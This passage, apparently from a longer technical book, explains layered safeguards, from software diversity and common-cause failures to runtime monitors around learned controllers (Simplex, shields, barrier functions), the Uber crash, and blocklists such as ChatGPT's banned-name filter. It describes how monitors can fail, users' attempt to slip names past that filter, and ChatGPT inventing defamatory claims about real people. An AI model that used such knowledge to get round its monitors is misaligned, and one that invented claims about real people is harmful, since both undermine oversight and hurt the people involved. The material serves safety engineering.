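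### Making the layers different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats the teams as interchangeable, so that the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input. If programs written with method A fail at an average rate of m₁ and those written with method B at m₂, then

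chance that both fail = m₁m₂ + c,

where c is the covariance of the two difficulties. The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the pair does better than independent layers would.

For example, the two layers in the table could each still fail on 1% of inputs overall and on half of a hard 1%, but with a different hard 1% for each layer. Both would then fail on only about 0.0075% of inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is slightly better than 1 in 10,000. The chance of a joint failure would fall by a factor of more than 30, although neither layer would be more accurate.

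Nobody can safely assume a negative correlation in advance. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in another experiment, though Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. If two methods are equally good on average, using both should still help when the covariance is positive, because the covariance will usually be smaller than the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. But if one method produces much less reliable programs, two programs from the better method may be safer than one from each, even if the methods are very different.

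Airbus and Boeing came to different conclusions about whether separately written software was worthwhile. Airbus deliberately used different methods for the flight control software of its A320. Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because it would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which are an important way of catching errors in the requirements. This objection seems serious, because every version would inherit any error in the requirements.

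Engineers can't calculate the failure rate of a pair of programs from the rates of its members, so they have to test the pair itself. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, a safety system must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000, and about 46,000 for less than 1 time in 10,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption that programs fail independently at the most extreme levels of reliability.

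### The beta factor

Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies the same reasoning to hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. Two pumps, for example, may both be more likely to fail in a hot room, so a failure of one is a reason to worry about the other. Engineers call several failures with a shared cause a common cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led the work on these failures, and they date its first guideline to a reactor safety study of 1975.

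The simplest allowance for common causes is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backup. The safety standard IEC 61508 suggests using it. If each of two identical components fails with probability p, then

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If two shutdown units each fail 1 time in 100 and β is 10%, the shared causes contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the coincidences contribute 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, or roughly 1 in 900, whereas independent units would both fail 1 time in 10,000. A third identical unit would reduce the total only to about 0.001, because the shared causes would disable it too, so the money would be better spent on removing one of those causes.

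In the earlier calculation for a chemical reactor, the faulty thermometer caused half of the shutdown's failures, so β was 50%. The two layers with the same hard inputs behave as if β were about 25%. Engineers can estimate β for hardware from records of past failures, but they have few such records for software, and a value that is right for one mixture of inputs may be quite wrong for another.

### The loss of Ariane 5

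When a backup runs the same program as the primary, β for software faults is practically 100%. The European rocket Ariane 5 had such a backup on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Two units measured the rocket's attitude and movement, one active and the other running alongside, ready to take over. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), they had identical hardware and software, and their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

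About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number, the "horizontal bias", into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. The number was too big, so the conversion caused an error. According to BTW Media, the two units failed about one data cycle apart. The rocket lost its guidance, veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The engineers had known that conversions like this could fail, and had protected four of the seven variables they identified as at risk. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was wrong for the horizontal bias. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit with it. The conversion wasn't needed at that point in the flight. It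 was part of a routine for aligning the unit on the launch pad, and the routine kept running after lift-off because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets.

The error led to the loss of the rocket only because the specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any such error. This rule was sensible for a random hardware fault, which would probably affect only one unit and leave the other to take over. Here it shut down two units with working hardware, in a vehicle that could not stop and wait.

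A backup with separately written software might not have saved the flight. A second team would have worked from the same specification, which did not include the new trajectory, and might have made the same judgement about the size of the number. The Inquiry Board suggested that the units keep supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude instead of shutting down, a remedy that did not require a second program.

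## Value limits and safety monitors around learned controllers, from the 1990s

A safeguard often only needs to detect answers that are too dangerous to accept, so it can be much easier to write than a second full program that works out the right answer. Engineers have long used this idea for controllers, the programs that repeatedly read a machine's sensors and send it commands. From the 1990s they built such guardrails around controllers too complex to verify, including neural networks.

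### Ranges, rates and clamps

The simplest guardrail for a number is a permitted range. Suppose a learned model recommends doses of a drug, and the hospital allows at most 8 units. If the model outputs 12, the guardrail can reject the value or clamp it to 8. Clamping a value u to a range from a to b gives max(a, min(b, u)).

If the patient needs 2 units, the clamp cuts the dose from 12 units to 8, which is still four times the right dose. If the model had output 7, the limit would have done nothing. A range catches implausible values, but a good model's most dangerous errors may be plausible. A limit of 3 would protect this patient but underdose another who needs 6.

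If a model controlling a drug pump requests an out-of-range dose, rejecting the request would be safer than clamping it to the limit. The request is evidence that the model has misjudged the patient. Clamping discards that evidence, while a nurse who saw the rejected request could investigate. But a system that rejects a value needs a fallback. A pump can skip a dose and sound an alarm, but an aircraft has to keep its control surfaces in some position. An Ariane 5 rocket was lost after one out-of-range number shut down two working inertial reference units.

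A rate limit restricts how much a value can change at once. If the last dose was 2 and doses may rise by only 1 at a time, a request for 12 becomes 3. This works much better than the range limit, as long as the last dose was right. But a patient whose need suddenly rises from 2 to 8 would not get the full amount until the sixth dose.

These limits work the same way no matter who or what makes the request. Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a pump that lets surgical patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can verify how a patient in pain will behave, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

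### The neural network on NASA's F-15

NASA's modified F-15, one of the two aircraft in the research flights that Ladkin describes, showed how a fixed limit can fail. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, explains how its neural network learned during flight and added corrections to a conventional control system's commands, to help the pilot cope with damage such as a jammed tail surface. The network ran on a single computer with no backup. The engineers worried most about a "hardover", in which a faulty command drives a control surface rapidly in one direction and holds it there. The pilot also required that switching the network off never change the aircraft's acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity).

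The first safety monitor checked measured quantities such as altitude, bank angle and acceleration against a list of limits. If any went out of range, the aircraft returned to its conventional controls. The engineers tested this with deliberate hardovers, evidently in a simulator. In one test, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to a peak of about 10.5 g. In another, the hardover rolled the aircraft and the engineers found the response unacceptable, but the monitor never triggered because the sideways acceleration stayed within its limit.

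They then added a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's commands rather than the aircraft's response. The limiter places a window around each command, and inside the window the command can change as fast as the hardware allows. The window follows the command slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then holds the command to the window's slower pace and stops the network from learning, presumably so that it doesn't adapt to the limiter itself. If this lasts 0.1 seconds for pitch, or 0.25 seconds for roll or yaw, the limiter switches the network off.

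With the floating limiter, the pitch-up fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g. The engineers also simulated hardovers at half-second intervals throughout a series of manoeuvres. In one case, a fault in the small forward wings produced a peak of 11 g without the limiter and about 2.5 g with it. Without the limiter, the predicted load on the front of the fuselage was more than twice the design limit.

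In a few simulations, the limiter switched the network off too early, almost as soon as the network engaged. This usually happened with the most severe damage, when a pilot would presumably want the network's help most. The limiter's settings also depended on the type and size of the damage, which the engineers had chosen in advance. After real damage, something would have to identify the fault before the limiter could be set.

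### Cooling a data centre

A cooling system changes slowly, which leaves more time to check each command. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google let neural networks from its AI laboratory DeepMind run the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, a system in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the combination that would use the least within its safety constraints.

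Eight safety mechanisms surrounded this process. The cloud system checked each action against a list of constraints from the data centre's operators, and the building's control system then checked the command against its own constraints. If the AI violated a constraint, the system moved smoothly to a neutral state. The operators could also return to conventional control rules at any time. The engineers restricted the AI to a narrow range of operation, which gave up some of the possible savings. Even so, the improvement in energy efficiency rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later.

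Another of the eight mechanisms discards any action in which the AI has low confidence. It is probably the least independent of them, because the AI estimates the confidence, and a wrong action will pass if that estimate is high. The check in the building is more independent, since it has its own rules and runs on the local control system, but both it and the AI could still be wrong if they relied on the same faulty thermometer.

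Gamble and Gao report energy figures but not how often any of the mechanisms were triggered, so it is unclear how much the AI depended on them.

### Allowed states and safe states

The 10.5 g peak on the F-15 illustrates a general problem with limits on measured quantities. A machine can be within its limits but already unable to stay there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but that state isn't safe. A state is safe only if the machine can avoid breaking the rules from then on, given the brakes, engine or steering it has.

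For a car, the safe states follow from the stopping distance. A car with speed v and constant braking a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), so at a distance d from the wall it is safe if

v² ≤ 2ad.

A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared and is 25 metres from a wall has a highest safe speed of 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. At 25 metres per second it needs 39 metres to stop, and no guardrail can prevent the collision, so a useful monitor has to act while the car can still stop.

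### The Simplex architecture

Sha's Simplex architecture is a general design for a monitor that acts in time. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then check whether the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. This is a recovery block, like the one in the 1985 experiment with professional programmers. It works especially well for sorting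 because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

A command to a machine is harder to check because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. Simplex instead checks whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. It pairs a complex, unverified controller that performs the task well with a simple one that performs less well. Engineers have verified that the simple controller keeps the machine safe when it starts from any state in a certain set, called the recoverable region. A decision module chooses between the two controllers.

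In each control cycle, the complex controller outputs a command, and the decision module predicts the state the machine would reach by the next cycle. If that state is in the recoverable region, the module sends the command to the machine. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, which is still safe because the machine has not yet left the region.

In the car example, the simple controller applies the brakes fully, and the recoverable region is v² ≤ 2ad. Suppose the car is 25 metres from the wall at 19.5 metres per second, and the complex controller commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. The car would then be moving at 19.8 metres per second with 23 metres left, where the highest safe speed is 19.2. The decision module therefore rejects the command and brakes. From 19.5 metres per second the car stops in 23.8 metres, just over a metre short of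 the wall.

A machine that starts in the recoverable region stays there, because the decision module accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state, and the simple controller keeps the machine in the region after every rejection. This holds whatever the complex controller does, even if it is a badly trained neural network or an attacker has replaced it.

Simplex offers much stronger protection than two programs that solve the same problem. With two such programs, the protection depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both, which is difficult to measure. In Simplex, the decision module catches every unsafe error by the complex controller if the design's assumptions hold, so the two can fail together only if an assumption is wrong.

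Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Boeing decided against having separate teams write its flight software, but the aircraft has two controllers of very different complexity. The normal controller is new and sophisticated, while the secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

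The guarantee also requires the safeguard to run on time. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the simple controller and the decision module must run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one can make the machine unsafe. The Therac-25's turntable check had a similar weakness because it ran in the same program as the code it guarded against. Sha and his collaborators proposed putting the simple controller on a separate programmable chip, where faults in the operating system can't reach it.

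The decision module must also choose when to give control back. If it does so as soon as the state looks safe, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out parts and is unpleasant for passengers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) avoids this by keeping the simple controller in charge long enough to stabilise the vehicle.

The hardest part is usually finding the recoverable region. One short formula was enough for the car, but an aircraft has many interacting variables. Engineers can use a smaller region that they can verify, though this causes more unnecessary interventions. They can also have the computer simulate the recovery from the current state during operation and check that it ends somewhere safe. This requires less mathematics in advance, but the simulation has to be fast and accurate. As late as October 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime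 Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* concluded that the way engineers characterise the recoverable region constrains any safe switching rule.

Checking the recovery during operation also removes the need to verify the backup controller. In each cycle, the backup controller can propose a complete escape manoeuvre, and the monitor stores the latest one that passes the check. If the next proposal fails, the machine carries out the stored manoeuvre. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such a system is safe. In their simulated groups of F-16 fighters, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably did not collide.

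### An automatic pull-up for pilots

The US Air Force already uses such a monitor on F-16s, where the complex controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and brought it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

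False alarms influenced this design at least as much as misses did. The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would be too late.

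The system also fails open, meaning that it must not take over if a subsystem it depends on has failed. This leaves the pilot without protection, but taking over could be worse. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. These trials can be dangerous. For example, a robot learning to use stairs may fall and break. A shield is a guardrail that blocks unsafe actions both during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a method for building shields automatically from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen.

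Roughly, the computer works backwards from the states that must never occur. Suppose a delivery robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and every step, including waiting, uses one unit of charge. The computer first marks every state in which the robot is away from the charger with no charge. Next it marks each state in which every available action might lead to a marked state. For example, a robot with one unit of charge that is two steps from the charger will run out whatever it does. The computer repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark. In this example, it eventually marks every state in which the robot has fewer units of charge than steps to the charger.

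The shield then blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. If the robot has four units of charge and is three steps from the charger, it may wait or move closer, but not move further away. Within these limits it is free to learn. In most of the 2017 paper's experiments, shielding also improved learning, perhaps because the learner spent less time on failures.

A model trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks, so removing the shield later could be dangerous. Similarly, the Therac-20's interlocks hid a software fault that became deadly on the Therac-25, which lacked them.

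According to the 2017 paper, the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. For the robot, that model is simple arithmetic, which holds as long as the battery gauge works and every step uses one unit. If a steep ramp used two, the shield's calculation would be wrong.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor leaves a command alone or replaces it completely, whereas a control barrier function lets a monitor change the command only as much as necessary. It is a formula h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The monitor allows h to decrease, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In a common version, the rule is

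rate of change of h ≥ −k × h,

where k is a positive number that the engineer chooses.

Take a robot that moves along a line towards a wall at position 10. Its position is x, so its distance from the wall is h = 10 − x. If it moves towards the wall at speed u, the distance changes at a rate of −u. With k = 0.5 the rule becomes −u ≥ −0.5(10 − x), or

u ≤ 0.5(10 − x).

At x = 8 the limit is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the monitor reduces a requested speed of 3 to 1. It leaves a request of 0.7 unchanged.

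| Position | Distance to the wall | Highest permitted speed | A requested speed of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This amounts to a clamp whose limit depends on the machine's state. A fixed speed limit of 1 would only delay the robot's collision with the wall. Under the state-dependent limit, if a robot starts at x = 8 and always moves at the maximum allowed speed, its distance from the wall shrinks to about 0.74 after two seconds and 0.27 after four, but never reaches zero.

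A larger k lets the robot go faster until it is close to the wall, but then it has to brake more abruptly. The monitor also has to update the speed often enough. If it set the speed to 1 at x = 8 and didn't update it for three seconds, the robot would hit the wall after two.

The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A car can't, so its barrier has to account for the stopping distance, for example h = 2ad − v². When there are several commands and several barriers, the monitor solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the requested one. Engineers have to show that a permitted command always exists. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle whose controller kept commanding full acceleration towards an obstacle. The Simplex monitors switched between full acceleration and full braking, while the barrier monitors intervened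 more gradually and kept a slightly larger margin.

### Wrong readings and wrong models

The guarantees behind Simplex, shields and barrier functions depend on correct measurements and a correct model of how the machine behaves. Suppose the robot's sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 2 units. At x = 8 the monitor then permits a speed of 2 instead of 1, and the robot may still be moving at a speed of 1 when it reaches the wall. If engineers know that the error can't exceed 2 units, they can place the barrier 2 units before the wall, but the robot can then no longer use that space.

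Errors in the model of the machine can be just as serious. The car that could stop from 20 metres per second in 25 metres needs 50 metres if rain halves its braking. If its monitor still assumes dry conditions and brakes only 25 metres from the wall, the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex may similarly stop working after physical damage, because the damaged machine no longer behaves like the one the engineers analysed. They propose a version meant to handle both software faults and physical failures.

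A learned controller and its monitor can also fail together when they share a sensor. If a laser scanner doesn't detect a glass wall, the controller will drive towards the wall and the monitor will allow it. The proof of safety covers any error by the controller, but not errors in the shared measurements. A bumper switch, though much cruder than a barrier function, would detect the glass on contact.

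### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had several layers of protection, but Uber had weakened most of them. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

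Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The company worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. It had also limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, although the local police determined that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. If braking at 0.71 g could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

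By a rough calculation, the car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour and was some 21 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. It needed about 23 metres to stop at 0.71 g, but only 18 at 0.92 g. Without the clamp and the delay, the car would probably still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to reach full force, but at a speed well below the actual 39 miles per hour. The clamp, which Uber had set to prevent one kind of harm, therefore made another kind worse.

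According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said it had disabled Volvo's automatic braking because the two companies' systems were incompatible. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without replacing all of its capabilities.

The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision if she had been paying attention. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine because they rarely have to intervene. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one.

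The car that killed Herzberg tracked her until the collision, but its software misinterpreted the sensor measurements. A monitor that relied on the same classifications and predictions would have made the same mistake. One that braked for any object near the car's path might have reacted sooner, but it would also have braked more often for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it and to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when it could not avoid a crash. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving, which restored a separate safety layer, and put a second operator back in each car. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging, but engineers who already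 know the details of a crash can easily design software that would have prevented it.

### Learned policies in operating systems

Learned models can often do better than hand-written rules at the small decisions an operating system constantly makes, such as which program to run next or which disk to read from. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to put guardrails around such models. A developer specifies a property that should hold, when to check it, and what to do if it doesn't hold. The software then turns this into a monitor inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

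Some of these properties concern the model's inputs, such as whether they still resemble the training data. Others concern its outputs, such as whether a memory allocation exceeds what the computer has. The most useful ones probably concern results, for example that no program should wait more than 100 milliseconds for its turn. Unlike a range limit, a check on results can catch plausible but wrong decisions.

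Saxena and colleagues demonstrate a guardrail on LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a solid-state disk will respond quickly. If it predicts a slow response, the system reads a copy of the data from another disk. When the model is wrong, it can send a request to a slow disk, and many such mistakes cancel out its benefits. The guardrail checks the rate of these mistakes once a second. If the rate exceeds 5%, the guardrail switches the model off and returns the system to its default behaviour. In their test, the average response time after the guardrail switched the model off was shorter than with LinnOS alone.

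This guardrail acts only after the model has made too many mistakes, which is fine when each mistake wastes a fraction of a millisecond. The drug-dosing model could have a similar check on its patients' blood tests, but some patients would already have received the wrong dose by the time it acted.

Saxena and colleagues also warn that correcting one guardrail violation may cause another, so that the system swings back and forth between them. They add that a malicious program might trigger a guardrail that retrains the model, to waste the computer's resources. They don't rely on shielding because it would need a model of the operating system, which is hard to build and only approximate, so developers would still have to monitor the real system.

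### An industrial robot and a human worker

Factory robots mostly follow fixed programs, which makes it hard for them to work around people. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project for Hitachi that tested a learned controller in simulation. A robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered its space in various ways. The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning and surrounded it with several protective measures based on TR 5469, the ISO and IEC report on functional safety and AI.

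Fraunhofer IKS ran 10,000 scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many ended with the task complete. Each safety measure made the arm safer, and all of them together made it safer than any one alone. In some scenarios, the measures stopped the arm when the learned controller would have finished safely without them. Fraunhofer IKS calls the resulting loss of productivity acceptable, but it publishes neither the safety rate nor the success rate, so the trade-off is hard to judge.

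Fraunhofer IKS takes the better combined result as a sign that the measures address different risks. That is reasonable, since combining measures that all caught the same cases would not improve the result. But the improvement doesn't show that the measures fail independently, just as it didn't for Knight and Leveson's groups of three programs.

### From robots to conversations

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, propose bringing this kind of monitoring to language models. They argue that most existing guardrails check one reply at a time, but harm in a conversation can build up gradually. For example, a model that supports people in distress may miss signs of danger spread over several messages, none of which is alarming on its own.

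The Grounded Observer, a system by Ramnauth and colleagues, pairs a language model with a second component that checks each proposed reply against a set of rules and the conversation so far. This component can block the reply, have the model write another, or steer the conversation elsewhere. Developers can change the rules without retraining the model. Ramnauth and colleagues used the system for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming conflicts in schools, and report that it reduced drift into undesirable behaviour.

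They acknowledge that the system gives no absolute formal guarantee, because the state of a conversation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into exact rules. A sensor could measure the position of the robot in front of the wall, and an equation related its speed to its distance. Nobody has a comparable way to measure a person's distress, or an equation for how a sentence will change it. The observer has to infer the person's state from their words, and if it uses another language model to do so, both models may misread the same remark.

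A conversation also has no obvious equivalent of full braking. The system can stop replying or call in a person, and either would be harmless in small talk. But silence may be dangerous for someone in crisis, and a therapist may not be available in the middle of the night.

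## Word lists and manual overrides, from 2015

A program can easily check whether a sentence contains a particular word, though no sensor can measure how the sentence will affect its reader. A blocklist is a list of words, patterns or items that a system may not produce. An override is a hand-written response or refusal that replaces the model's answer to a known input. *Planning for Mistakes* lists both among the common guardrails that involve no machine learning. Companies often add them quickly after a model makes an embarrassing mistake, and several such cases since 2015 became public enough for outsiders to test the results.

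### How a blocklist works

The program first normalises the text, converting different ways of writing the same thing to one form. It might change capitals to lower case, remove accents and replace digits with the letters they resemble, so that "1D10T" becomes "idiot". It then splits the text into words and compares them with the list. An entry can be an exact string or a pattern, such as "idiot" followed by any letters, which also covers "idiots" and "idiotic". If a word matches, the program drops the output or replaces it, perhaps with asterisks, a stock reply or the model's second choice.

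Suppose Kästner's email program bans the strings "sex" and "idiot". It can match them anywhere in a suggested reply, including inside longer words, or only as whole words.

| Suggested reply | Match inside words | Match whole words only | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| You idiot. | Block | Block | Block |
| What an idiotic idea. | Block | Allow | Block |
| See you in Essex on Friday. | Block | Allow | Allow |
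| What sex is the puppy? | Block | Block | Allow |
| Everyone would be happier if you left. | Allow | Allow | Block |

Searching inside words catches "idiotic" but also blocks Essex, an English county. Matching whole words allows Essex but misses "idiotic". The designer can fix the first problem with an exception for Essex and the second with a longer list of insults, but Sussex will then need an exception too. A better matching rule would not help with the last two rows, because "sex" is an ordinary word in a question about a puppy and the cruel sentence contains no word that anyone would ban.

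Normalisation involves a similar trade-off. A program that deletes spaces and hyphens to catch "s-e-x" will turn "these X-rays" into "thesexrays" and block a doctor's email.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from applying that label to anything, and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

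WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. Searches for baboons, gibbons and orangutans worked. The block evidently applied to words rather than kinds of animal, because the app could still find capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey".

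The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) tested the app again, using 44 images. It still found no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and now missed baboons and orangutans too. Lemurs were the only primates it recognised. The block had apparently widened over five years, even though image recognition had improved a great deal. Apple's photo app had the same gap, and returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, for example on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

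It is harder to tell whether the block is still in place in late 2026. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports a complaint that the app's newer AI search struggles to find photos of a monkey at the zoo. But users complain about that search generally, so failing to find a monkey is no longer clear evidence of a blocklist.

Google told The New York Times that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label, "at least for a while". People rarely need an app to find a gorilla, and the mistake repeats an old racist insult. With billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will happen to somebody. These seem good reasons for the block as an emergency measure,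 and no other fix available in 2015 could have guaranteed that the app would not use the word again.

The block did not change the model, however, or its training images, which two former employees said had included too few Black people. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril tested Google Vision, a separate image-labelling service. It gave the label "Mammals" to a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters but not to a similar picture of light-skinned ones. In most of the other cartoons tested, darkening a character's skin was enough to produce an animal label. These results suggest how an error can survive a blocklist by appearing under a related, unblocked label. They don't prove that the model in Google Photos still confused people with apes, because the tests used drawings and a different product.

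Google may have fixed the model long ago. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated in 2023 that Google and Apple could by then distinguish primates from people but did not want to risk another mistake. Google Lens, the company's visual search tool, did not name a gorilla when The New York Times tried it, but it did show pictures of other gorillas as similar images. Outsiders can't tell whether the model has been fixed, because the block hides the label whether or not the model would now apply it correctly.

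Google handled another error differently. In 2020 Google Vision labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun", but labelled it a "tool" when a light-coloured overlay covered the hand. According to Kayser-Bril, Google kept the "gun" label but now shows it only when the model's confidence is high. The service can still detect guns, but the fix works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

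### Pronouns in Gmail

Gmail's Smart Compose finishes sentences while the user types. During testing, a Google researcher wrote about meeting an investor, and the program suggested the question "Do you want to meet him?" Google responded by banning gendered pronouns from all suggestions. Reuters made the ban public in November 2018 in a report that Global News ran as *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, but Google told Mashable that the ban had been in place since the feature launched that May.

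The team first tried to keep the pronouns. According to Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 11/28/2018* (2018), product manager Paul Lambert said that they had tried several solutions but none was completely reliable. The problem is hard because "him" is a fine suggestion after "my brother is in town" but a poor one after "I'm meeting an investor". A program has to work out from the rest of the message whether the writer has indicated the person's gender, and the model had already failed to do this. A ban avoids that task but also removes correct suggestions. Lambert said that it affected fewer than 1% of cases, and in those the user types the word.

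A list suits this problem unusually well because English has only a handful of gendered pronouns and rarely gains new ones, so the list can be complete. Checking it is also fast, which matters because Smart Compose updates its suggestions at every keystroke. Wu (2018), in *Smart Compose*, gives an ideal response time of under 100 milliseconds, and looking up a few words takes a tiny fraction of that. But the list blocks only the pronouns. A suggestion that began "Dear Sir" would also imply that the investor is a man, and it would pass unless "sir" were banned too.

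### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the name "David Mayer" ended their conversations with a message that the chatbot was unable to produce a response. 404 Media found that "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley", the names of two law professors, had the same effect anywhere in a prompt. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user.

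At least two of the names were on the list because the model had generated false stories about real people. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually a whistleblower. Hood threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also linked Turley to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened, citing a newspaper article as evidence. David Faber and Guido Scorza were also on the list.

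Users tried to get around the filter by writing a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to read it from right to left, but the chat still ended. The reversed name contained no banned string, so the filter must have caught the name in ChatGPT's reply. Checking replies helps here because, however indirectly a user asks, a reply can't do the named person much harm unless it contains the name. But a false story about "the mayor" would presumably have passed if the reply never gave Hood's name.

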